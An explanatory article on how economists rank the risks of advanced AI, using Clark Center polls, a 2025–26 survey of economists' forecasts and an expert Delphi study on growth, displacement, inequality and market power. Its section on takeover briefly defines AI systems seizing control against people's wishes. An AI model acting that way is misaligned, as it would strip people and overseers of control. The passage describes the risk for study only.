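# How economists rank the risks of advanced AI

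## What it means for economists to rank AI's risks

Economists have mostly treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology that changes work, prices and incomes, much as electricity and computers did. When they consider the dangers of far more capable systems, they usually worry most about labour displacement (machines taking over tasks people were paid to do), wider inequality, market power (a firm's ability to keep prices above cost because rivals are few or weak), and the chance that AI adds less to productivity than hoped. They give little weight to runaway economic growth or to AI systems seizing control from people.

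That order is inferred, because no known poll has asked economists to rank a full list of AI risks. It rests on three kinds of indirect evidence, which can produce different rankings: what economists study and ask about, what probabilities they give, and how large a loss of welfare they calculate.

The closest thing to a complete ranking comes from specialists in AI risk rather than economists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 of these specialists to rate 24 risks over five years. They used the Delphi method, in which respondents see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, three risks tied for first at 3.49: dangerous capabilities in AI systems, races between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. The same panel produced a different order when its members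 picked their three top concerns instead. Races between developers fell out of the top five, and overreliance on AI rose from 20th place to 8th. This is partly because specialists rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose any risk as a top concern.

The study's severity scale also makes it hard to compare economic harms with extreme ones. Its top level, "catastrophic", starts at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. That sum is roughly a third of one percent of annual US output, so an ordinary recession could fall in the same category as human extinction. The panel gave five risks, including inequality and unemployment, a better than 10% chance of catastrophe even after sensible countermeasures. This is weak evidence that the panel thought inequality and unemployment was as bad as the other four.

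### Attention, probability and loss

The easiest evidence to collect on how economists rank AI's risks is what they study. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held a conference on "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work. The organisers told authors to assume that such a technology exists and to think through the consequences. The editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describe the sixteen resulting papers in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. The papers cover topics including innovation, market concentration, displaced workers, the supply of reliable information and the future of taxation. Only the last, by Charles Jones, puts a monetary value on human extinction. The blurb for NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* follows the same order,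 with a list of challenges that begins with labour displacement and ends with "even possible existential risks to humanity". Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, a separate programme for future work, includes safety risks as one of nine "Grand Challenges".

The wider literature also leans towards work, but it shows why the number of papers on a topic is a poor measure of how much economists worry about it. *Mapping the Landscape of the Economics of AI Literature*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Surveys*, used software to sort more than 4,600 papers by topic. They clustered on supply chains, labour markets and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Mapping the AI literature* (Poquiz and Hampton, 2025), from an earlier stage of the project, found that applications in human resources made up the largest share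 of published studies. The many papers on supply chains don't imply that economists are especially worried about them. The article also lists the measurement of AI-driven growth as a neglected topic, though few questions matter more to economists. A shortage of papers on AI takeover may mean that economists think it unlikely, or that they have no data on takeovers to analyse.

Survey questions have the same ambiguity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey of economists so far, has four main results, on economic growth, productivity, workforce participation and the distribution of wealth. The Clark Center's polls of leading economists have also included questions on growth and unemployment. These topics reflect what the people who wrote the questions thought worth knowing, and the answers cannot show how much a respondent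 fears extinction.

Probabilities show more directly how an economist ranks a risk. One who gives an AI takeover one chance in a thousand plainly ranks it low. But a probability applies to a precisely defined event, and it changes a great deal with the definition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters. In the round behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. None of these figures comes from economists alone. The report on LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 60 economists among 277 experts; the others were computer scientists,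 people in industry and staff of policy institutes.

Naming a risk as a worry is also different from assigning it a probability. Karanam reports that only about 3% of the AI researchers in one survey voiced existential worries, while a larger group worried about controlling future systems. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance can still talk about who is using AI today when asked what troubles them about it.

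The remaining method is to multiply each risk's impact by its likelihood. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends that organisations order risks this way. Economists would state the impact as a loss of welfare, meaning how much worse off people become. An invented example shows how much this ranking can differ from those the other two methods produce. Suppose a country faces two dangers. Displacement would permanently lower living standards by 4%, and a catastrophe would destroy everything.

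| Invented danger | Papers about it | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 200 | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Catastrophe | 5 | 3% | 100% | 3% |

Displacement ranks first by a wide margin on attention and probability, while the catastrophe ranks first on expected loss. But the expected-loss ranking depends on the catastrophe having a 3% chance of happening. At 2% the two risks tie, and at 1% displacement ranks first on every measure. Nobody can tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 3% chance with much confidence.

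The loss column also depends on a judgement about how to weigh losses that fall unevenly. Suppose everyone starts with the same income, and the 4% average loss comes from one person in ten losing 40% while the rest lose nothing. Economists often assume that each halving of income is equally bad, whatever the starting point. On that assumption, the concentrated loss is as bad as a 5% cut for everybody, and the expected loss from displacement rises to 2.5%. The same assumption gives no usable answer for extinction, because it makes the loss of all income infinitely bad. A calculation of extinction risk therefore has to put a separate monetary value on being alive. Charles Jones does this to arrive at safety spending of more than 1% of national output a year.

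The claim that economists rank AI takeover last could mean that they think it very unlikely, that they have not studied it, or that they have multiplied its probability by the harm it would cause and found the expected loss small. Evidence for the first two is much easier to find than evidence for the third.

### The economic terms

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

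output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K stands for capital (machines, buildings, software) and L for labour. Set K and L to 100 and A to 1, and output is 100. Ten percent more machines raise it to about 104 and not to 110, because the same number of workers now has more machines to run.

The term A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. If A rises by 1%, the same labour and capital produce 1% more output. TFP is the usual measure of technical progress, and arguments over whether AI will disappoint are largely about how fast TFP will grow.

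The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. In the formula above, with competitive markets, workers receive 60 of the 100, so the labour share is 60%. It stays at 60% however many machines the economy adds, which makes the formula a poor model of automation. Economists who model automation let the share change. If machines take over tasks so that output rises to 120 while total pay stays at 60, the labour share falls to 50%. Workers as a group earn the same as before, and the owners receive all of the extra 20.

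Displacement can also barely affect the unemployment rate, which counts only people who are looking for work, as a share of those who are working or looking. The labour force participation rate is the share of all adults who are working or looking, and Karger and colleagues put it at 62% for the United States. In a group of 100 adults, for example, 59 might be working and 3 looking. If AI eliminates five of their jobs and the people who held them don't look for new ones, the participation rate falls from 62% to 57%, but the unemployment rate rises only from 4.8% to 5.3%.

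- If all five people keep looking, unemployment jumps from about 5% to 13% and participation stays at 62%.
- If all five retire or give up, unemployment barely moves and participation falls to 57%.

A low unemployment rate is thus weak evidence that AI has not displaced any workers. The labor force participation rate is also an imperfect measure, because it also falls when a population ages.

The least familiar term, and the one on which the growth models depend most, is the elasticity of substitution: a number for how easily one input or task can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Imagine a drug company that needs two equally important tasks, designing molecules and testing them on patients. It starts with one unit of each and an output of 1. Then AI makes design a hundred times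 as plentiful, while testing stays as it was. The standard formula for this case, with quantities a and b of the two tasks, is

output = (½a^r + ½b^r)^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

At an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula becomes the square root of a × b.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after the hundredfold increase in design |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | about 30 |

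At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited design would not raise output above 2. Testing has become a bottleneck task, or weak link, which is a task that AI cannot yet do and that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. The scarce input always limits output in this way when the elasticity is below 1, but above 1 the plentiful input can make up for it. Two economists can therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still expect very different growth, because one assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and the other assumes 2.

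### Explosive growth, existential risk and takeover

Explosive growth means economic growth about ten times as fast as today's, often put at 30% a year. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three and is almost fourteen times its original size after a decade. Many people would welcome such growth, which is not a harm in itself. It belongs in a discussion of risk because it usually rests on the same premise as the worst outcomes on wages and control, that AI could replace people at almost every task. Economists who dismiss explosive growth have often rejected that premise.

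Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Most of the cited estimates are for less severe outcomes. A million deaths, the figure in the Delphi study, would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, and the deaths of a tenth of humanity, LEAP's threshold, would leave more than seven billion people alive.

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over human affairs against people's wishes. It overlaps with existential risk, but either could occur without the other. People could use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone without any takeover, and a takeover could in principle leave everyone alive and comfortable. Takeover is also a different kind of risk from job loss. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction and labour-market effects as a systemic risk, because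 labour-market effects can come from systems that work exactly as their makers intended.

### What AI can do in late 2026

Most of the economists' forecasts and calculations date from 2023 to early 2026, and AI has become more capable since. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR, which measures the length of task AI can handle, found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

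Predicting how capable AI will become is different from predicting how it will affect output and jobs. Only the first kind of prediction has had a clear test so far, so an economist who underestimated the technology in 2024 may still have been right about the economy.

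## The Clark Center's polls of leading economists, 2023 to 2026

The Clark Center for Global Markets, part of the University of Chicago's business school, regularly polls two panels of prominent economists, one American and one European. Since 2023 it has asked them about AI in more than a dozen polls. The panellists vote and comment on AI's effects on growth, jobs and market power, but don't give probabilities. The panels' membership is fairly stable, and some of their views have changed little.

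### How the panels work

The two panels have over 80 members between them, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page. Most are professors at universities such as MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and the London School of Economics, and several have won the Nobel prize. Only a few study AI, and the members also vote on defence spending, bank failures and city-owned grocery stores.

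The centre asks panellists whether they strongly agree, agree, are uncertain, disagree or strongly disagree with a statement. They can also say they have no opinion, and many add a short comment. Panellists rate their confidence on a scale up to 10, and the centre's headline results weight each answer by that rating, so one very confident person can shift the result. In a 2023 poll on growth, Nicholas Bloom of Stanford was the only member of the European panel to disagree, with a confidence of 10. He was one of 39 voters, but his answer made up about 5% of the weighted total.

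A large share of "uncertain" votes partly reflects panellists' confidence that a question has no answer yet. Caroline Hoxby, also at Stanford, voted "uncertain" on AI and growth with a confidence of 10 because she had seen no convincing analysis.

Most of the statements are about a "substantial" effect, which the centre defines, without giving a number, as one large enough to "make a difference that matters for the behavior involved". In late 2025 Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute agreed that AI would substantially raise income growth. He thought it more likely than not that productivity growth would rise by at least half a percentage point. Explosive growth would mean a rise of more than 25 points, so agreeing that AI will raise growth substantially is not evidence that an economist expects explosive growth.

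### Growth and social disruption in 2023

The Clark Center lists every panellist's vote in its 2023 and 2024 polls, and the totals here for those years come from adding up the lists. The first pair of polls asked whether ten years of AI use would substantially raise growth in real income per person in America and Western Europe over the following two decades. In the American poll, *AI and Productivity Growth*, 18 economists agreed, 19 were uncertain and one, William Nordhaus of Yale, disagreed. In the European poll of the same name, 17 agreed, 21 were uncertain and one, Bloom, disagreed.

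Few of the doubters questioned AI's future capabilities. Daron Acemoglu of MIT called the breakthroughs impressive but saw no evidence that firms could use them effectively in production. Blanchard, who was uncertain at this point, noted that apparent breakthroughs don't always raise measured TFP. Bloom pointed out that growth had slowed since the 1950s despite many amazing inventions, and thought ten years was far too short for any invention to change GDP.

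The second statement was that AI would have a substantially bigger effect on growth than the internet had over the previous two decades. Eight Americans agreed, 25 were uncertain and five disagreed. Five Europeans agreed, 31 were uncertain and three disagreed. One reason for the uncertainty, noted by Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth, was that economists still dispute how much the internet added to growth, so they had no agreed figure to compare AI with. Richard Thaler, also at Booth, thought the internet had added little, and asked why AI would do more if "Internet plus smart phone did not move the needle".

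This comparison is a better guide than the first statement to what the panels thought of explosive growth. Nobody believes the internet produced anything close to 30% growth a year, so anyone who thought such growth the most likely result of AI should have agreed. Only 13 of the 77 voters did. The rest could still have given explosive growth a modest chance, because someone who puts it at 20% could reasonably answer "uncertain".

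The European panel came closest to judging the risk of a catastrophe in another 2023 poll, the Clark Center's *AI, Innovation and Society*. The economists responded to a statement that advances in AI, whether or not they raised productivity, were "likely to create deep challenges for society" that would be difficult to anticipate, plan for and contain. Its examples were labour markets, politics, disinformation, privacy, crime and warfare. Thirty-five economists agreed, 14 of them strongly, while four were uncertain and none disagreed.

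These panels usually split, but they were nearly unanimous here, on a statement that covers so many harms that an economist worried only about fake news could agree with it. Blanchard said that earlier general-purpose technologies had brought similar challenges, and Karl Whelan of University College Dublin said the same of the internet. Luis Garicano of LSE considered the effects on political discourse and labour markets almost certain "even without taking into account the larger concerns" of some neural-network experts. Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona named monopoly as the biggest economic danger and left the technological dangers to computer scientists.

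Even so, 31 of the 39 economists who took a position in the same poll agreed that an effective national ban on chatbots like ChatGPT would measurably harm innovation. Seven were uncertain and one disagreed.

### Market power and earnings in 2023

Later in 2023 the centre asked both panels about market power. One statement was that the problems market power causes in digital markets would increase substantially, and another was that AI would be "a highly concentrated industry, dominated by a handful of players". A third, more optimistic statement was that AI offered newcomers substantial opportunities in markets that a few firms had dominated.

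The American comments published with the poll were mostly about economies of scale. Darrell Duffie of Stanford expected large firms to gain from having more user data and bigger server farms. José Scheinkman of Columbia saw the same forces that had concentrated the market for search engines. Nordhaus disagreed. He thought entry was cheap and noted that Google had declared a "code red" when it learned of its new competition. David Autor of MIT accepted that newcomers would have openings, but expected established firms to buy some of them up, as Facebook had done. Several panellists doubted that AI was a single industry. Jonathan Levin of Stanford found it plausible that a few firms would control the core technology while its applications spread everywhere.

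The centre then polled economists on the labour market. The poll's three statements, listed on the Clark Center's *European Economic Experts Panel* page, were that over ten years AI would reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers, make the returns to education substantially less certain, and measurably increase income inequality.

The first and third of these can conflict, because high-skilled workers such as lawyers and programmers already earn more than most. If AI cuts only their pay, inequality falls. In the American comments published by the Clark Center, Autor thought a fall in inequality slightly more likely than a rise, and Judith Chevalier of Yale found it plausible. Acemoglu expected less educated, lower-paid workers to bear most of the burden of displacement. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT expected AI to help the most skilled and displace those in the middle.

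### Antitrust and slowing AI in 2024

After the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024, the Clark Center asked its European panel whether the law would put European technology firms at a disadvantage and whether clear rules would encourage research and innovation. Both questions were about how regulation affects business rather than how dangerous AI is.

The next pair of polls did address that. The Clark Center ran the American poll, *Regulating AI*, directly after one on proposed tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, which dates it to mid-2024. On the first question, nine economists agreed that antitrust investigations of the leading AI firms would lead to substantially lower prices, 19 were uncertain and ten disagreed. They were more hopeful about the effect on competition and innovation, with 13 agreeing, 18 uncertain and seven disagreeing. Fiona Scott Morton of Yale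 disagreed about prices but strongly agreed about competition. Robert Shimer of Chicago thought antitrust was more likely to stifle such a young industry.

On the Clark Center's European panel, 30 economists agreed that US antitrust investigations were warranted, eight were uncertain and one disagreed. The gap between those 30 votes and the Americans' 13 is poor evidence that Europeans worried more about market power, because the Americans had to predict what investigations would achieve, while the Europeans only had to say whether they were worth holding. Charles Wyplosz of the Graduate Institute in Geneva agreed even though he suspected that the markets were already strongly contested.

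Both polls then included a question on whether to slow AI down, again worded differently. The Americans responded to the statement that potential harms "are better assessed by market deployment" than by seeking to slow research and implementation. The Europeans responded to roughly the reverse statement, that slowing the use of AI would be a more effective way to assess harms than releasing it and assessing them afterwards.

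| Panel | Prefer deployment | Uncertain | Reject deployment or prefer slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| Europe | 11 | 18 | 10 |

Two more Americans had no opinion. The last column overstates American support for a slowdown, because several economists rejected the choice they were given. Nordhaus wrote that he wanted neither option and that AI needed oversight. Acemoglu wanted more competition and much better regulation, which might mean slowing the big firms' investments. Others objected only to testing AI on the public. Autor wrote, "Not every dangerous product should be first released on the market", and Oliver Hart of Harvard saw no reason to think markets would protect people from AI's harms.

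Opponents of slowing AI development mostly doubted that it could work. Lubos Pastor of Chicago Booth argued that a country can slow only its own development and would soon fall behind. Shimer, who voted "uncertain", feared that researchers elsewhere would then build the leading systems, potentially causing greater harm. Blanchard wasn't sure what slowing AI would mean in practice or how anyone would enforce it. An economist could accept all of these arguments about feasibility and still think AI extremely dangerous.

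Of the 77 economists who answered the two polls, only Silvana Tenreyro of LSE gave existential risk as a reason. She agreed, with a confidence of 4, that slowing AI was the better course, and cited Charles Jones's case for it.

### Growth again in late 2025

In late 2025, the centre asked both panels about growth again, this time whether adopting AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, the American vote was 46% agreeing, 47% uncertain and 8% disagreeing, according to the Clark Center's column *AI and Growth*. These results can be compared with the 2023 votes if the earlier votes are weighted in the same way.

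| Panel and year | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| US, late 2025 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, 2023 | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| Europe, late 2025 | 44% | 50% | 6% |

Support was similar in the two polls, despite more than two years of rapid progress in AI between them. Economists may still have become somewhat more optimistic, because the later statement covered only the decade to 2035, whereas Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley had read the 2023 version as a question about 2033 to 2053, a much later payoff. The evidence for this is weak, since Bloom and Eric Maskin of Harvard had both read the 2023 statement as concerning the first ten years.

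The disagreement was still more about firms than technology. Acemoglu, whose own model predicts a small gain, wrote that applications able to raise productivity substantially "aren't around yet" and that complex organisations would need time to adopt them. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth expected substantial gains and warned that early statistics would probably understate them. In published comments from the European panel, Ricardo Reis of LSE put the likely boost to productivity growth at 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points and called that significant. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD also expected growth to rise, but not by enough to count as substantial. Some of the division between "agree" and "uncertain" may therefore come from how each economist understood "substantial".

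A February 2026 poll provides more indirect evidence. Nearly 60% of the economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, according to Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), an asset manager's newsletter. The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Explosive growth would probably raise it sharply, because firms would borrow to invest and households that expected to be much richer would save less. Most of the panel evidently didn't expect such growth. But the net effect could also be small because two larger effects offset each other, with faster growth raising the rate and wider inequality, which tends to increase saving, lowering it.

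### Unemployment and earnings, 2025 to 2026

The European panel's late 2025 poll also included a statement that AI would substantially raise unemployment over ten years. The centre's column reports only the growth results, but the comments show that many panellists thought unemployment was the wrong thing to measure. Elias Papaioannou of London Business School was unsure about the statement but firmly expected labour force participation to fall. Jan Pieter Krahnen of Goethe University Frankfurt expected far more people to change jobs than to lose work altogether. Reis saw little evidence, in theory or data, that automation raises unemployment in the long run, but Blanchard suggested that history might not be a guide this time.

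An earlier survey found less hesitation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023) reported on a May 2023 poll by the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, two European research networks. Of the panel, 63% expected AI to have no effect on employment rates in rich countries over the decade, and 27% expected higher unemployment. But more than half lacked confidence in their answers, and some of them would presumably have chosen "uncertain" in the Clark Center's format. On growth, 64% expected AI to raise global economic growth to between 4% and 6% a year. Growth had already averaged 4%, so that range runs from almost no change to a 50% increase in the growth rate.

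In May 2026, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), the American panel was asked whether AI would substantially increase unemployment rates in advanced countries over ten years. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports that 9% agreed, 25% disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain, weighted by confidence. Many more expected lower pay, with 51% agreeing that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, 36% uncertain and 13% disagreeing. And 69% agreed that the returns to education would become substantially less certain.

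The panellists' comments on the Clark Center's poll page help explain the gap between 9% and 51%. Iván Werning of MIT compared AI to an increase in the supply of skilled labour, which would ordinarily lower its price. Wages can fall this way without anyone losing a job. Scheinkman expected unemployment in countries where wages are rigid, and expected wages to stagnate or fall elsewhere. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth noted that labour-displacing technologies have historically reduced labour force participation rather than raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought workers with obsolete skills would be more likely to drop out of the labour market.

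So the 9% is a poor measure of how much the panel worried about displacement. Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley was more confident that inequality would rise, through lower wages at the bottom, than that unemployment would rise. The centre had replaced its 2023 statement on inequality with the one on unemployment, so the panel did not vote on inequality in this poll.

Predictions of lower pay for skilled workers also had little data to support them. Syverson said early studies showed no sign of a decline in pay, and Acemoglu called the evidence outside coding "scant". Acemoglu expected displaced high-skilled workers to adapt and take jobs from less skilled workers, in which case the less skilled would lose most, rather than the workers the statement was about.

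### The order the answers imply

There is no ranking, so a rough order has to come from comparing how many economists agreed with each statement. The 2023 and 2024 shares below are again calculated from weighted individual votes.

| Statement | Panel | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will create deep challenges for society | Europe, 2023 | 92% |
| Antitrust investigations of leading AI firms are warranted | Europe, 2024 | 81% |
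| Returns to education will be less certain | US, 2026 | 69% |
| Many high-skilled workers' earnings potential will suffer | US, 2026 | 51% |
| Slowing AI is a better way to assess harms than deployment | Europe, 2024 | 29% |
| Unemployment will rise substantially | US, 2026 | 9% |

Market power and lost earnings rank well above mass unemployment. The only clean comparison is within the May 2026 poll, where the same economists voted on both earnings and unemployment. The other rows mix panels, years and kinds of statement. Agreement also measures how likely or reasonable a statement seems, not how bad the outcome would be. Almost all economists could agree that AI will make a degree a riskier investment without considering that a serious harm.

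The polls give less support to the common view that economists worry about disappointing productivity. In late 2025, only 8% of the American vote and 6% of the European vote was against the prediction that AI would substantially raise growth. About half was uncertain, which shows that the panels took the possibility of disappointment seriously, but not that they expected it.

Takeover and extinction are missing from the table because none of the AI statements concerned catastrophes of that kind. The Clark Center's index of poll topics has an entry for "catastrophic risk" but none for extinction, existential risk or takeover. In the American growth poll of 2023, takeover came up only as a joke, when Christopher Udry of Northwestern agreed that AI would raise growth, "that or take over the world". The European panel did vote in 2026 on whether relying on foreign AI, chips and cloud computing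 carried substantial economic risks, according to another edition of the Clark Center's *European Economic Experts Panel* page.

A direct question about extinction in the same format would not help much, because an economist who gives it a 5% chance and one who gives it no chance would both disagree that AI is likely to cause it.

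## The 2025–26 survey of economists' forecasts

Karger and colleagues asked economists for numerical forecasts, whereas the Clark Center's panellists voted on statements. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists forecast growth, work and inequality in the United States for 2030 and 2050. They forecast what they expected to happen, and also what would happen if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid.

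Most of the economists surveyed expected AI to improve greatly and the economy to stay close to its recent trend. Even assuming that machines outdo people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist forecast growth of only 3% to 4% a year. Under the same assumption, economists also forecast a large fall in labour force participation and the most concentrated wealth since the 1930s.

### Three scenarios for 2030

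The survey also covered 52 "AI experts" who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. It took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour and could win $500 prizes for the best written explanations, so their answers probably reflect more thought than answers to a poll.

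All respondents estimated the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI overall by the end of 2030. The scenarios covered software, robots, research and creative work, and their standards for software and robots are the easiest to compare.

| Scenario | Software | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
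| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Do the dishes as fast as people; robo-taxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Can assist in any home or factory in the world | 14.0% |

An AI ability counted only if it was as cheap and reliable as the human equivalent. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would use these abilities, since regulation or the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing organisations could limit adoption. The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar odds, with AI experts at 16% and superforecasters at 13%.

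### The forecasts

The table gives the economists' median answers. The "expected" columns give their forecasts with no scenario assumed. The latest figures are for 2025, except those for wealth and household income, which are for 2023.

| Measure | Latest | Expected, 2030 | Expected, 2050 | Rapid, 2030 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
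| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $93,175 | $87,000 | $100,000 |

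None of the forecasts in the growth row is close to explosive growth. Growth of 3.5% a year would double the economy in 20 years instead of 28. The United States grew faster, at about 4% a year, from 1951 to 1973. The highest median forecast from any group was 5.3%, from AI experts for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario.

The economists didn't expect AI to disappoint either, at least by the standard of recent decades. Their forecast of 2.5% growth to 2030 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. They expected TFP growth to rise by about half a percentage point by 2050, similar to the boost from information technology in the late 1990s.

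The effects on distribution are larger. In the rapid scenario, economists expect workers' share of national income to fall by ten percentage points and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth, a share they last held in 1939. Karger and colleagues calculate that output in 2050 would be 25% higher in the rapid scenario than in the economists' ordinary forecast, but median household income would be only about 7% higher. AI experts were gloomier, forecasting a labour share of 40% and a median income of $95,000.

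The economists forecast that unemployment would barely change, even in a scenario where machines surpass people at most physical and mental work. They expected displaced workers to leave the labour force, as several Clark Center panellists had predicted. For workers aged 20 to 24, whose recent job losses are disputed, they forecast 11% unemployment in 2030 in the rapid scenario, up from about 8%.

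The economists also sorted occupations into those likely to grow and those likely to shrink by 2030. Health professionals and personal care workers ranked near the top for expected growth, and clerks and machine operators near the bottom. These answers were not clearly related to an earlier study's measure of how much of each job a language model could speed up. The economists may have been thinking about demand for care in an ageing country as much as about AI.

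None of the forecasts concerned market power, so the survey is no help in placing it among economists' worries.

### The calculation behind "10 million lost jobs"

The survey's best-known number is an estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. No economist forecast that figure. Karger and colleagues derived it from the participation forecasts:

1. Participation was 62% in February 2026, and the median forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario is 55%, a fall of 7 points.
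2. In the slow scenario the median forecast is 59.2%, a fall of 2.8 points. They attribute this part to ageing and other causes unrelated to AI.
3. That leaves 4.2 points, or about 60% of the fall, for AI.
4. The United States has about 270 million civilians aged 16 and over outside institutions such as prisons. Multiplying by 4.2% gives about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million because the method is so imprecise.

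The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on what the rapid scenario is compared with, and it applies only to that scenario, which the economists gave a 14% chance. Their ordinary forecast for 2050 is 58.3%, which is 0.9 percentage points below the slow scenario. Applying the same method to that gap gives about 2.4 million people.

The number should arguably be higher. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, expects participation of about 62% in 2050, after allowing for an ageing population. The economists' forecast for the slow scenario is three percentage points lower. Either they were more pessimistic about demography than the CBO, or they included some displacement by AI in a scenario meant to include almost none. The rapid scenario would leave about 19 million fewer people in the labour force than the CBO projects.

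Lower participation also doesn't correspond exactly to "lost jobs". A few respondents noted that some people might stop working because AI had made them rich enough, and people who lose a job but keep looking still count as participants. The economists' unemployment forecasts are one point higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Including them raises the estimate from 11 million to about 12 million fewer people in work.

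### How wide the forecasts are

For some questions, respondents also gave a range, with a 10% chance that the true figure would fall below it and a 10% chance that it would fall above it. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's range was 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s and 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation in 2050. At 61%, participation would be almost unchanged from today, while at 45.5% more than 40 million people would have left the labour force.

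Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' forecasts into a single distribution, which reflects both each economist's uncertainty and the disagreement among them. In that distribution, participation has about a one-in-seven chance of falling below 45% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The median of 55% is therefore a poor guide to how bad economists thought displacement could be.

The tail for growth is thinner. In the rapid scenario, the pooled distribution gives about a 5% chance of growth above 10% a year in the late 2040s, compared with about 1% when no scenario is assumed. These are the survey's closest figures to a probability of explosive growth, for which the usual threshold is 30% a year.

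These figures are rough because the researchers fitted a bell curve to each economist's three numbers, and the curve's shape largely determines how much probability falls far from the middle. They also capped the pooled distributions at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the measures of spread. A forecast of 12% growth therefore looks the same in these distributions as one of 40%.

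The cap did not apply to individual answers, so it could not have hidden a large group of economists who expected explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, three-quarters of the economists saw no more than a one-in-ten chance of growth above 10% in the late 2040s, even though AI had surpassed people at most tasks well over a decade earlier. The AI experts were far more divided, and a quarter of them put their *median* forecast at 10% or more.

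### The reasons economists gave

The economists explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify the main themes and tag each mention, and checked the themes by hand. The most common reason for expecting modest growth from powerful AI was that firms would adopt it slowly and unevenly. Economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise measured productivity. Others cited the time needed to build power plants and data centres, or expected trade wars, ageing and lower immigration to offset some of the gains. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

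Slow adoption is a better reason for a low growth forecast for 2030 than for 2050. By the late 2040s, the AI described in the rapid scenario would have been available for at least fifteen years, at no more than the cost of a human worker. An economist who still expects 3.5% growth at that point must believe either that adoption will take a generation or that something else will limit output.

In explaining their TFP forecasts, economists raised a measurement problem. AI needs enormous investment in chips, buildings and energy, and extra output from having more capital doesn't count as TFP growth. Some also noted that firms spend heavily on retraining and new procedures before they see any benefit. The official accounts do not record this spending as investment, so productivity can look weak at first and jump later.

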